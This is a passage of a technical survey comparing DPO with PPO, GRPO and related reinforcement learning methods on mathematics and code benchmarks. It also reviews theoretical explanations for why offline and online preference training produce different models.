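SAGE did better than training on all the pairs for every model, while random subsets of the same size did worse. The gains are modest. On the 7-billion-parameter model, two competition sets with 70 problems in total account for nearly three-quarters of the 2.4-point advantage. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with five random seeds only on the smallest model, where SAGE averaged 37.3% and training on all the pairs averaged 36.1%, each with a standard deviation of 0.6.

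## Experiments that compare DPO with reinforcement learning on code and mathematics

In the best-known comparison on a reasoning task, reinforcement learning did far better than DPO. Xu and colleagues trained Code Llama, Meta's open family of programming models, on competition problems from the CodeContests dataset. The 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% of the test problems after SFT and 22.4% after PPO. Iterative DPO lowered the score to 3.2%, and plain DPO to zero.

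PPO's reward came from running test cases, so this result is not evidence about learned reward models. Later experiments that kept more of the training the same for both methods found much smaller gaps, and one found almost none.

### Test cases as the reward

For each CodeContests problem, the trained model wrote 1,000 Python programs. These were run on the example tests in the problem statement, and ten of them were then run on hidden tests. In PPO training, a program earned a reward of 10 if it passed every test case and 0 otherwise.

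Plain DPO used correct and incorrect programs that came with the dataset, so neither program in a pair came from the policy. After one pass through these pairs, the model wrote many meaningless fragments of code. The squeezing effect could cause this, because DPO was lowering the probability of programs that the policy would rarely write. Too high a learning rate could also cause it. Iterative DPO used the model's own programs, labelled by test cases, and still did worse than SFT, so off-policy data cannot explain the whole gap.

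Xu and colleagues give more detail about iterative DPO for APPS, a similar dataset with three levels of difficulty. The model wrote five programs per problem, and test cases determined which were correct. If all five failed, the researchers used a solution from the dataset as the chosen response. This probably happened often, because the 34-billion-parameter SFT model solved only 10.1% of the interview-level test problems in five attempts. If the training problems were about as hard, the chosen program came from the dataset in roughly nine out of ten interview-level pairs.

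The table shows results for the 34-billion-parameter model. APPS scores are pass@5, and each PPO row adds one change to the row above it.

| Training | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition | CodeContests, pass@10 | CodeContests, pass@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 0.9% | 12.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% | – | – |
| PPO with batches of 64 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% | 4.3% | 7.7% |
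| + normalised advantages | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% | 6.8% | 15.4% |
| + large batches | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% | 5.1% | 19.6% |
| + moving reference model | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 6.8% | 21.4% |

Normalising the advantages puts them on a common scale within each batch. The reference model slowly follows the policy, so the KL penalty does not keep the policy close to the original SFT model.

Without these changes, PPO did far worse on APPS than iterative DPO. Xu and colleagues say that large batches helped most, and accuracy did rise with batch size at every level of difficulty when they trained the 13-billion-parameter model. On introductory problems, however, normalising the advantages added 20.1 points and larger batches only 4.2. The researchers added the changes in a fixed order, so these figures do not measure how much large batches would have helped on their own.

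The main results therefore compare iterative DPO with a version of PPO that the researchers had improved in three steps. Iterative DPO's performance also depends on its settings. For example, Pang and colleagues got much better results on GSM8K after adding a likelihood term to the loss.

With 13 billion parameters, PPO scored higher than SFT on all three levels of APPS problems. With 7 billion, it scored 29.4% on introductory problems, compared with 30.0% for SFT, and was slightly behind on the harder levels too. Iterative DPO scored below SFT at every size and level.

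The CodeContests results also bear on whether reinforcement learning only sharpens a model. PPO with small batches raised pass@10 but lowered pass@1,000, as expected if the policy concentrates on fewer solutions. The final version raised pass@1,000 from 12.0% to 21.4%, so it solved problems that the SFT model had failed 1,000 times. This doesn't rule out sharpening, because a model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has only about a 10% chance of solving it within 1,000.

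### The same preference pairs for both methods

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, compared DPO with PPO starting from Tülu 2 13B, a version of Llama 2 already trained with SFT. They trained it with DPO on preference pairs and, separately, with PPO on the same prompts, using a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same pairs.

They repeated this with five datasets, each with at most 60,908 pairs. The reasoning score is the average of the results on GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of difficult tasks. The coding score is the average of the results on two sets of short programming problems. Before preference training, the model scored 47.8 on reasoning and 45.1 on coding.

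| Preference data | Reasoning, DPO | Reasoning, PPO | Coding, DPO | Coding, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange (votes on web answers) | 47.8 | 47.8 | 42.4 | 46.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (people) | 50.2 | 49.2 | 45.9 | 46.4 |
| HH-RLHF (people) | 47.6 | 48.6 | 44.2 | 45.9 |
| Nectar (synthetic) | 45.8 | 51.2 | 39.0 | 45.6 |
| UltraFeedback (synthetic) | 50.9 | 52.0 | 45.9 | 47.7 |

On average, PPO scored 1.3 points higher than DPO in reasoning and 2.9 points higher in coding. Most of the reasoning advantage comes from the Nectar dataset, without which PPO's average lead falls to 0.3 points in reasoning and 2.0 in coding. More than half of the 2.9-point coding gap arises because DPO made the model worse. DPO lowered the average coding score from 45.1 to 43.5, while PPO raised it to 46.4.

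PPO-trained models were also far more likely to write out their steps for mathematics and reasoning problems, even without a worked example to copy. Ivison and colleagues suggest this may explain the improvement in reasoning. If so, PPO may have made the model use its existing ability more often without making individual steps more reliable.

Both methods used the same labels, but only PPO used a separate reward model and fresh samples, so the experiment cannot show whether the reward model or the fresh samples helped.

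### What larger reward models added

Ivison and colleagues then trained with PPO on the UltraFeedback prompts using different reward models. They tried a larger model and a mixture of preference data that included step labels from PRM800K. RewardBench tests whether a reward model ranks pairs of responses correctly. The next column shows the average gain on several tests when the reward model picks the best of 16 responses from the SFT model.

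| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 gain | GSM8K after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | +5.8 | 53.0% |
| 13B, mixed data | 79.8 | +7.3 | 51.0% |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | +10.3 | 58.0% |
| 70B, mixed data | 73.9 | +9.5 | 51.5% |

The SFT model scored 46.0% on GSM8K. With UltraFeedback data, increasing the reward model from 13 to 70 billion parameters raised the GSM8K score after PPO by 5 points but made little difference on most other tests. The reward model with the best RewardBench score produced the worst policy on GSM8K. This fits Razin and colleagues' finding that accuracy alone does not make a reward model effective for training, although Ivison and colleagues did not measure the variance of the rewards.

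The choice of prompts also mattered. When PPO used unlabelled prompts from the GSM8K training set and a 70-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy reached 62%. But with the 13-billion-parameter UltraFeedback reward model, PPO produced a worse policy from mathematics prompts than from general ones, perhaps because the reward model scored unfamiliar problems inaccurately.

A stronger starting model reduced the benefit. After SFT, Llama 3 8B scored 58.6 in reasoning. DPO lowered this to 56.2, and PPO with an 8-billion-parameter reward model lowered it to 57.0. Only PPO with the 70-billion-parameter reward model improved it, to 60.8. With the same reward model but a mixture containing more mathematics and code prompts, the reasoning score fell to 40.6. All of these runs lowered the coding score.

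### Changing only how fresh the samples are

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of fresh samples from that of the loss. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on problems from NuminaMath, a public collection with known answers, and used a checker for every method. For DPO, they paired a random correct response with a random incorrect response to the same problem. They skipped problems whose responses were all correct or all incorrect.

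The experiments varied $s$, the number of training updates between refreshes of the model that generates the responses. Offline DPO never refreshes it, online DPO refreshes it after every update ($s=1$), and semi-online DPO refreshes it after every 10 or 100 updates. The GRPO runs were fully online and left out the division by the standard deviation.

| Training | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AMC 2023 |
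|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 33.9% | 23.7% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 28.8% |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=100$ | 58.9% | 39.3% | 35.1% |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=10$ | 57.2% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Online DPO, $s=1$ | 58.7% | 39.6% | 32.9% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 33.6% |

On MATH-500, the 500-problem MATH test, offline DPO gained 6.3 points and online DPO gained 11.3. With fresh samples, DPO and GRPO differed by less than a point on all three tests. These differences are small compared with the standard errors, which were about 1.2 points on MATH-500 and 5 on AMC, an American school competition.

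This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that fresh samples matter more than the choice between the two losses. Refreshing the generator every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing it after every update, so the samples did not need to be completely fresh. In practice, this lets machines generate a large batch of responses in parallel while training continues.

Lanchantin and colleagues tried several changes to the online DPO loss. Adding a likelihood term did not help, probably because the chosen responses did not become much less likely without it. Neither pairing every correct response with every incorrect one nor combining the DPO loss with GRPO's made a substantial difference.

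DPO still needed careful tuning. Training often diverged suddenly, though a larger stabilising constant in the optimiser made this less common. If the reference model stayed fixed while the policy changed, responses could collapse to a very short length, and accuracy also fell. DPO therefore matched GRPO only with suitable settings, and this result comes from one starting model.

The same researchers also trained the model on chat prompts, using online DPO with labels from a learned reward model. Its MATH-500 score fell from 47.4% to 35.0%, whereas training on mathematics with a checker had raised it to 58.7%. Combining both kinds of prompt and label gave 57.3%. The separate runs used the same loss and equally fresh samples but differed in both prompts and labels, so they cannot show how well a learned reward model would have worked on the mathematics problems.

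### Repeating the comparison with stronger models

Zhang and Stratos (2026), in *ReNCE*, argue that Lanchantin and colleagues' MATH-500 scores, all below 60%, are too low to support strong conclusions. They attribute the low scores to in-house training data, but the training data, NuminaMath, is public, and the starting model is a more likely cause. Zhang and Stratos started from Qwen3-4B, which scores 84.5% on MATH-500 without further training.

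They trained it with a checker on two public datasets and compared semi-online DPO with GRPO and DAPO, a refined version of GRPO. Among other changes, DAPO discards problems whose responses all receive the same reward and penalises overly long responses. Their own method is ReNCE.

| Test | No training | Semi-online DPO | GRPO | DAPO | ReNCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OlympiadBench | 44.7% | 59.6% | 58.5% | 63.2% | 62.6% |
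| Minerva Math | 41.7% | 46.6% | 44.6% | 46.3% | 46.6% |
| MATH-500 | 84.5% | 93.5% | 92.5% | 93.5% | 93.2% |
| AMC | 55.7% | 78.0% | 73.8% | 82.5% | 78.9% |
| AIME 2024 | 32.5% | 37.5% | 44.2% | 49.2% | 53.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 19.2% | 31.7% | 48.3% | 35.8% | 43.3% |
| Average | 46.4% | 57.8% | 60.3% | 61.8% | 63.0% |

Zhang and Stratos conclude that GRPO and DAPO significantly outperform DPO. GRPO's advantage comes entirely from the two AIME tests, which have 30 problems each. DPO did better on the other four tests, by an average of 2.1 points. GRPO's lead of 16.6 points on AIME 2025 amounts to about five problems. DAPO's lead is more convincing because it is still about 2 points without the AIME tests.

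The runs also used different amounts of data. GRPO trained on 200 batches of fresh samples with four updates on each, while DPO and DAPO trained on 80 batches with 16 updates on each. GRPO therefore made fewer updates in total, and each batch had less time to become outdated. Zhang and Stratos chose four updates per batch for GRPO because it did substantially better with four than with 16.

ReNCE is closely related to DPO. For each correct response $y$ in a group, it maximises

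$$\log\frac{\exp(s(y))}{\exp(s(y))+\sum_{y'\in\mathcal N}\exp(s(y'))},\qquad s(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}+\alpha\,m(y),$$

where $\mathcal N$ contains the incorrect responses and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the group. The margin $m(y)$ is the gap between $y$'s reward and the best reward in the group. With one incorrect response and no margin, the expression becomes $\log\sigma(s(y)-s(y'))$, which is the DPO objective with the old policy as the reference model.

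A method built on DPO's implicit reward can therefore match GRPO and DAPO in this setting. ReNCE also adds a KL penalty and trains only on problems where at least half of the responses are incorrect, so its 5.2-point lead over semi-online DPO does not come from one change.

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) found a larger gap in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, where they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on NuminaMath with a checker. Iterative DPO averaged 48.8% across MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench, compared with 52.5% for PPO and 56.3% for GRPO. They ran iterative DPO in a different codebase from the other methods, which could explain some of the gap. Minerva Math accounts for almost two-thirds of the difference between DPO and GRPO, and DPO was level with PPO on OlympiadBench.

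Xiong and colleagues also tested a form of expert iteration that fine-tunes only on correct responses. It averaged 52.3%, or 56.1% with PPO's clipped probability ratio. Training on incorrect responses cannot explain why this method beat DPO, because it doesn't use them. In separate tests, GRPO outperformed a simpler reinforcement learning method mostly because it left out problems on which every response was wrong. This is unlikely to explain why GRPO beat DPO, because DPO cannot form a pair from such problems and so leaves them out too.

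*Programming by Backprop* (2025) reports a small experiment on random arithmetic in which DPO did considerably better than SFT, and GRPO did better still. The paper suggests that GRPO may have done better because of its fresh samples, but the methods also used different losses.

### Offline training that preserves or improves accuracy

Some 2026 results look more favourable to offline training. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on solutions that came from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and were labelled by a checker. DPO reached 93.5% on GSM8K, while five other offline methods, including SFT and an offline version of GRPO, scored between 87% and 88%.

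The untrained model already scored 94.0% on GSM8K, so DPO preserved its accuracy while the other offline methods reduced it. In a consistently trained set of models, DPO scored 94.2% and online GRPO 93.7%. GSM8K is too easy for this model, so these scores can't show whether either method improved its reasoning.

The harder test, AIME 2026, has only 30 problems. The paper gives DPO's score as 30.0% in one place and 13.3% in another, a difference of five problems. In the second set of results, online GRPO scored 20.0% and the untrained model 16.7%, a difference of one problem.

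DPO also used a learning rate a tenth of that used for the other offline methods, and trained on about 1,800 pairs instead of 75,000 solutions. It changed the model's weights much less, which may be why it did less damage. Nikolich and colleagues warn that their accuracy results cannot separate the effect of the loss from that of the learning rate.

They mainly asked whether the methods change the weights in the same direction. They measured this by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Offline GRPO's change had a similarity of about 0.74 to SFT's, while online GRPO's had only 0.025. Fresh samples therefore seem to have affected the direction more than GRPO's loss did. But DPO, which was also offline, produced a change nearly perpendicular to SFT's, so a method does not need fresh samples to move the weights in a different direction from SFT.

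*PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* (Lu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) provides a stronger example of offline training that improves a model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 666,000 solutions from DeepSeek-R1, then selected 6,068 difficult problems and sampled eight solutions to each from the fine-tuned model. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, compared the answers with the known ones. They gave correct solutions a reward of 1 and incorrect ones −1. After filtering, 30,215 solutions remained, split almost evenly between correct and incorrect.

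Training used no pairs and no reference model. It minimised

$$\mathcal L=-\sum_i R_i\,\bar p_i,\qquad \bar p_i=\exp\left(\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)}{|y_i|}\right),$$

where $R_i$ is the reward and $\bar p_i$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If the tokens have an average log-probability of −0.1, $\bar p_i$ is 0.90. It cannot fall below zero, and the downward push on an incorrect solution fades as $\bar p_i$ becomes small. This limit is loose. By the time $\bar p_i$ reaches 0.05, the log-probability of a 30,000-token trace has fallen to about −90,000.

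Average accuracy over 32 attempts per problem rose from 85.7% to 90.9% on AIME 2024 and from 84.2% to 85.6% on AIME 2025. Responses also became 36% and 53% longer, respectively, so the model used more computation at test time. The AIME 2025 gain amounts to less than half a problem, though averaging over many attempts makes small changes easier to detect.

Lu and colleagues argue that offline training is more stable and efficient than GRPO, but they did not train the same model with GRPO or DPO. Their result shows that fixed samples can still help a model that already reasons well. They expect the method to suit such models best, because it cannot learn from solutions the model discovers later in training.

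### Accuracy and the quality of the traces

Most of these experiments measure only final answers. In *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Mohammadi, Kozák and Giachanou (2025) also scored the written reasoning. They trained four Qwen2.5-Instruct models and tested them on 200 GSM8K questions.

DPO used 1,200 ready-made preference pairs. GRPO used a similar number of GSM8K problems and sampled four responses to each. GRPO's rewards came from rules that checked the answer, the format and the numbers in the reasoning. The scores come from greedy decoding, in which the model picks the most probable token at each step.

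| Model size | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 31.5% | 25.0% |
| 3B | 16.5% | 5.5% |
| 7B | 43.5% | 72.0% |
| 14B | 74.0% | 75.5% |

The difference at 14 billion parameters is three questions, and both models scored 88.5% with majority voting. The sharp fall at 3 billion parameters suggests that the training settings were unsuitable, as the researchers acknowledge. Every run used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$, but in Nikolich and colleagues' experiment, DPO diverged at rates above a tenth of that. Without scores for the untrained models, it is also unclear how much either method helped.

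GRPO's advantage was larger on the two measures of reasoning. The first measure used a model that judges whether one text logically implies another to compare each trace with the reference solution. At 14 billion parameters, GRPO scored 0.49 on average and DPO scored 0.31. For the second, a larger language model rated the traces for coherence and correctness, and the average scores were 0.75 for GRPO and 0.58 for DPO.

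Mohammadi and colleagues interpret these scores as evidence that GRPO's traces are more faithful, meaning that they better reflect how the model reached its answer. Both measures assess only the text of the trace, so they don't test this. Faithfulness could be tested by adding a misleading hint to the prompt and checking whether the trace mentions the hint when the answer changes. The results do suggest that equally accurate models can write solutions of different quality, but they don't show why, because the labels, samples and loss all differed between the two methods.

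### Which choices each experiment varied

The table compares the experiments by where the reward is located, how recently the samples were generated and where the labels come from. No policy trained in these experiments had more than 34 billion parameters.

| Experiment | Separate or implicit reward | Fresh or fixed samples | Source of labels | Other important differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues: plain DPO and PPO on CodeContests | Varied | Varied | Same kind: program correctness | Only PPO learned from its own programs |
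| Xu and colleagues: iterative DPO and PPO on APPS | Varied | Partly varied | Same: test cases | Dataset solutions in some DPO pairs; extensive PPO tuning |
| Ivison and colleagues: DPO and PPO | Varied | Varied | Same preference pairs | PPO generated additional responses |
| Lanchantin and colleagues: offline and online DPO | Same | Varied | Same: checker | Reference model updates |
| Lanchantin and colleagues: online DPO and GRPO | Varied | Same | Same: checker | DPO trained on one pair per problem, GRPO on the whole group |
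| Lanchantin and colleagues: online DPO on mathematics and on chat | Same | Same | Varied: checker or reward model | Different prompts |
| Zhang and Stratos: semi-online DPO and GRPO | Varied | Nearly the same | Same: checker | Number of batches and updates |
| Xiong and colleagues: iterative DPO and GRPO | Varied | Partly varied | Same: checker | Different codebases |
| Nikolich and colleagues: DPO and offline GRPO | Varied | Same: fixed | Same: checker | Learning rate and amount of data |
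| Nikolich and colleagues: DPO and online GRPO | Varied | Varied | Same: checker | Solutions from a stronger model for DPO only |
| Mohammadi and colleagues: DPO and GRPO | Varied | Varied | Varied: preference dataset or rules | Three passes through the data for DPO, one for GRPO |
| Lu and colleagues: before and after offline training | No comparison | No comparison | No comparison | Longer responses after training |

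## Why two routes to the same optimum give different models

DPO and reward modelling followed by reinforcement learning share an optimum only under idealised conditions, so if the trained models differ, some condition has failed. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause by comparing offline and online training while keeping almost everything else the same. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, starting each run from the same SFT checkpoint and the same human preference pairs. The offline run applied DPO to those pairs. For the online run, they trained a reward model on the pairs, using the same network with one extra linear layer. They then sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with the reward model and applied the same DPO loss to the best and worst.

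With GPT-4o as the judge, the online policy's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, although both runs took the same number of gradient steps. A round of online training with no new human labels also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO.

This is odd, because all the reward model's information about people's preferences comes from the same pairs, and sampling from the policy can't add any. Swamy and colleagues also prove that if the reward model and the policy's implicit reward can express exactly the same reward functions, exact optimisation gives the same policy by either route. This holds however few pairs there are, provided the policy can represent the solution. Researchers have proposed several explanations for the gap, and these explanations lead to different predictions.

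| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Fresh samples reach better responses | The gap is largest when good responses are rare under the reference model |
| The pairs cover too few responses | The gap shrinks as coverage improves |
| The reward is simpler than the policy | The gap disappears when judging is as hard as writing |
| The policy cannot represent the optimum | The gap can remain with unlimited data and full coverage |
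| The implicit reward relies on wording | The implicit reward fails on paraphrases more than on new subjects |

### Fresh samples and coverage

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compared training methods on toy problems, synthetic language tasks and two instruction-following datasets. It found that sampling from the current policy helps most when the best responses are unlikely under the reference model, and that offline supervised training can work well when the reference model already produces those responses often.

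Suppose the reference model finds the best kind of solution once in 10,000 attempts. A fixed dataset with ten samples per problem will contain almost none of these solutions. Online training can learn to produce them in stages, by first reinforcing mediocre solutions that make better ones more likely. If the reference model finds the best kind 30% of the time, the fixed dataset will contain plenty.

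Tajwar and colleagues also found that pushing down the probability of bad responses helps, as both DPO and PPO do, and that this benefit adds to the benefit of fresh samples. Their theoretical explanation is that imitation pushes up the probability of every good response, whereas DPO and PPO can quickly concentrate probability on a few. DPO therefore has the benefit of pushing down bad responses even when its data is fixed.

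Swamy and colleagues object that the reward model only guesses the labels of the fresh samples, and that one could in principle compute the best policy from its scores without sampling. To test whether extra samples might still make the optimisation easier, they nearly tripled the number of prompts in the online run. The win rate hardly changed. However, the smaller run already had 25 fresh samples per prompt, so the test doesn't show that those samples were unnecessary.

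The objection also does not apply to training with a checker, because the checker gives each new solution a correct label that the original dataset did not contain. Fresh samples therefore add information. In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics experiments, which used a checker, online DPO clearly outperformed offline DPO.

The coverage explanation concerns responses that the preference pairs leave out. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, proved that DPO needs stronger coverage than online reinforcement learning does. For DPO, they require a constant $C$ such that

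$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C$$

for every response and every policy that training could produce. Online reinforcement learning can manage with less because it measures the KL penalty on the policy's own samples, including responses outside the dataset.

If a reward model's scores for a prompt differ by at most $B$, the best policy can't multiply any response's reference probability by more than $e^{B/\beta}$. With $B=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$, a response with a reference probability of one in a million can rise to at most about 1 in 6,700. DPO's implicit reward has no such limit, so the loss doesn't prevent a much larger increase for a response outside the data.

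The condition is extremely hard to meet for reasoning. One way to guarantee it is for the reference model to give every response a probability of at least $1/C$. A typical trace of a thousand tokens can have a log-probability of −105, so $C$ would have to exceed $10^{45}$.

Poor coverage probably contributes to the gap, but Swamy and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that coverage explains all of it. In earlier experiments, giving DPO an additional KL penalty measured on fresh samples narrowed the gap but did not close it. SimPO performs well even though its loss has no reference model. In their own experiment, the gap remained when the offline and online runs used the same form of regularisation.

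### A reward that is simpler than the policy

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging a response is often easier than writing one, which they call a generation–verification gap. They give the example of a maze, where judging a route only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to choose the right direction in every cell.

If the reward is simple, a few preference pairs may be enough to identify it. Reinforcement learning then looks for the best policy for that reward. Together, these two stages consider only policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches all the policies the network can represent. Many of those policies fit the training pairs equally well but do badly on other prompts.

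The reward model and the policy are networks of nearly the same size, so the reward model could represent complicated rewards too. Swamy and colleagues therefore assume that training tends to find simple functions first, as other research on neural networks suggests. They also prove that restricting DPO-style training to the policies that are optimal for simple rewards would give the same result as the two-stage method of training a reward model and then optimising against it, if the networks can represent the solutions. Nobody knows how to impose that restriction directly, but in practice the two-stage method imposes it indirectly.

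A natural objection is that DPO learns a reward as well. Swamy and colleagues reply with a result from *From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024), by Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues. Because a language model writes a response piece by piece, its implicit reward has to work at each step. For a next step $s$ after a partial solution $s_{<k}$, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(s\mid x,s_{<k})\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s\mid x,s_{<k})\,e^{Q(s)/\beta},\qquad Q(s)=\beta\log\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,s_{<k},s)}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big].$$

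The function $Q$ measures how promising a step is, by averaging over all the ways the reference model might finish the solution. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, it depends on the chance $p$ that the reference model succeeds from there:

$$Q=\beta\log\big(p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p\big).$$

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to choose either of two steps, one leading to a correct solution 90% of the time and the other 10%. With $\beta=1$, the values of $Q$ are 0.93 and 0.16, and the best policy chooses the better step 68% of the time. A reward model only has to score whether the finished solution is right, but the best policy depends on the chance of success from every partial solution, so learning the implicit reward is as hard as learning the policy itself.

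Swamy and colleagues checked that summaries are easier to judge than to write by using reward models of different sizes to choose the best of several summaries. A reward model much smaller than the policy chose about as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better. They then looked for tasks where the advantage of online training should disappear.

In one test, the summaries had only two words, which makes writing a summary little harder than judging it. Online training improved the offline policy's win rate by about one point at most. In another test, the reward was ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written one. A reward model can predict this score exactly only if it has the information in the human summary, and a policy with that information could produce the same summary. Online training did not raise the score. Another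 pass of offline DPO raised it slightly, so the policy still had room to improve.

Both results match the prediction, but other explanations fit them too. A reward model has no access to the human summary for a new prompt, so its ROUGE-L rankings may have been too inaccurate to improve the policy. Two-word summaries also give the policy fewer ways to produce responses that the data doesn't cover.

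If the hypothesis is right, the gap should also close with enough preference pairs, because they would eventually determine the policy everywhere. Swamy and colleagues found the same gap of 10 to 12 points at every dataset size they tried, and suggest that even the full dataset was far too small. They may be right, but that leaves the prediction untested. They expect larger gaps on tasks that need long planning. Reasoning problems seem to fit that description, but the experiments covered only summarisation.

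### When the policy cannot represent the optimum

The assumption that the policy can represent the optimum can fail even with unlimited data. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, give an example with three possible responses. Suppose that A and B are correct solutions by different methods, with a reward of 1, and that C is a muddled mixture of the two, with a reward of 0. The reference model gives each a probability of one third. The policy has a single adjustable number $t$ and can produce only

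$$(\pi_A,\pi_B,\pi_C)=\frac{(e^{t},\,e^{-t},\,1)}{e^{t}+e^{-t}+1}.$$

A reward model can easily store the scores 1, 1 and 0. The best unrestricted policy would divide nearly all the probability equally between A and B. This policy can't do that, because $\pi_A=\pi_B$ requires $t=0$, which makes C equally likely. Working through the example with $\beta=0.1$ gives these results:

| Training | A | B | C | KL-penalised objective |
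|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best unrestricted policy | 50% | 50% | under 0.01% | 0.96 |
| Reinforcement learning on the learned reward | over 99.9% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0.89 |
| DPO | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.67 |

Reinforcement learning gives up one of the correct methods to avoid the mixture, though choosing B instead of A would be just as good. With DPO, the comparisons of A with C push $t$ up and those of B with C push it down by the same amount, so the policy never moves. Changing $\beta$ or the size of the reward makes no difference. DPO fits the policy to the differences between rewards, whereas reinforcement learning searches the available policies for the one with the highest objective.

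When only the reward model is limited, DPO has the advantage. Suppose the reward model had to score C halfway between A and B, but the policy could represent any distribution. The reward model would score all three equally, so reinforcement learning would leave the reference model unchanged, while DPO would find the best policy. When both the reward model and the policy are limited, either method can produce the better policy. Shi and colleagues also prove that when only the policy is limited, online DPO does not always close the gap with reinforcement learning, even with a sampling scheme designed to help it.

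They tested these predictions with GPT-2-large (774 million parameters), using an existing model of harmlessness as the true reward. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. Reinforcement learning did better than online DPO with the limited policy and the true reward, but worse with the limited reward model. These results agree with the theory, but the researchers created the limits deliberately and did not test reasoning.

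The theory is harder to apply to existing results. Shi and colleagues suggest that DPO beat PPO in the original sentiment experiment because the reward model was weak. But DPO also beat a version of PPO that used the classifier's true scores, which a weak reward model can't explain.

Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO can make such a policy worse than the reference model. They describe DPO as finding the implicit reward closest to the true one, measured with more weight on pairs that appear more often in the data. These weights affect the result only when the policy can't represent the true reward.

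They use the same kind of policy but give A, B and C rewards of 2, 3 and 1. Suppose nearly all the pairs compare A with C. People usually prefer A, so DPO raises A's probability. Under the policy's restriction, this lowers B's probability, even though B is the best response. With $\beta=2$, B's probability falls from 33% to 19% and the average reward from 2 to 1.88. Reinforcement learning on the true reward would move $t$ the other way, raising B's probability to about 45% and the average reward to 2.13.

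This failure depends on the uneven choice of pairs. If all three comparisons were equally common, DPO would raise B's probability. Scarce data can't explain the failure, because the result assumes unlimited labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model. Nor can missing responses, because every response has a reference probability of one third, so Song and colleagues' coverage condition holds with $C=3$. Developers who build pairs from reasoning traces usually choose which solutions to compare, so their pairs may not reflect how often the reference model produces each solution.

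Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each response in the training set. These numbers can account for the part of the true reward that the policy can't represent. A penalty restricts them to changes that would not alter the policy reinforcement learning arrives at, at least for small departures from the reference model. To test the method, they trained Llama-3.1-8B and measured its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions.

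| Training data | Questions | No training | DPO | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (general instructions) | All subjects | 25.4% | 27.1% | 39.3% |
| UltraFeedback (general instructions) | Mathematics | 11.8% | 16.5% | 22.3% |
| Other MMLU-Pro questions | All subjects | 25.4% | 46.6% | 52.0% |
| Other MMLU-Pro questions | Mathematics | 11.8% | 29.0% | 30.8% |

The gain was much smaller when the training questions resembled the test. AuxDPO also did better overall than IPO and DPO-Positive. The comparison did not include reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how much of the usual gap comes from the limits of the policy.

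Even when both networks can represent the solution, one may need more data to find it. Shi and colleagues study a task with two-token responses in which the reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. Because the policy also has to predict what follows the first token, its implicit reward may depend on all $d$ features. With $n$ pairs, the reward model's error is at most about $k\log d/n$, while DPO's is at least about $d/n$ once $n$ is large compared with $d^2$. For $k=10$, $d=1{,}000$ and a million pairs, these bounds are 0.00007 and 0.001, ignoring constants.

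This supports the idea that a simple reward can require a complicated policy, but the proof uses an unusual reward model. That model finds the relevant features by searching over combinations of features, which is impractical when there are many. The error bound for a practical alternative is $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, or about 0.008 here, which is worse than DPO's error. But in an experiment with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, ordinary reward models outperformed the implicit reward when data was scarce.

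### An implicit reward that relies on wording

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compare how well an ordinary, or explicit, reward model and the implicit reward rank existing responses. Both can start from the same language model and use the same pairs and loss, yet earlier studies had found that the implicit reward was usually less accurate on new pairs.

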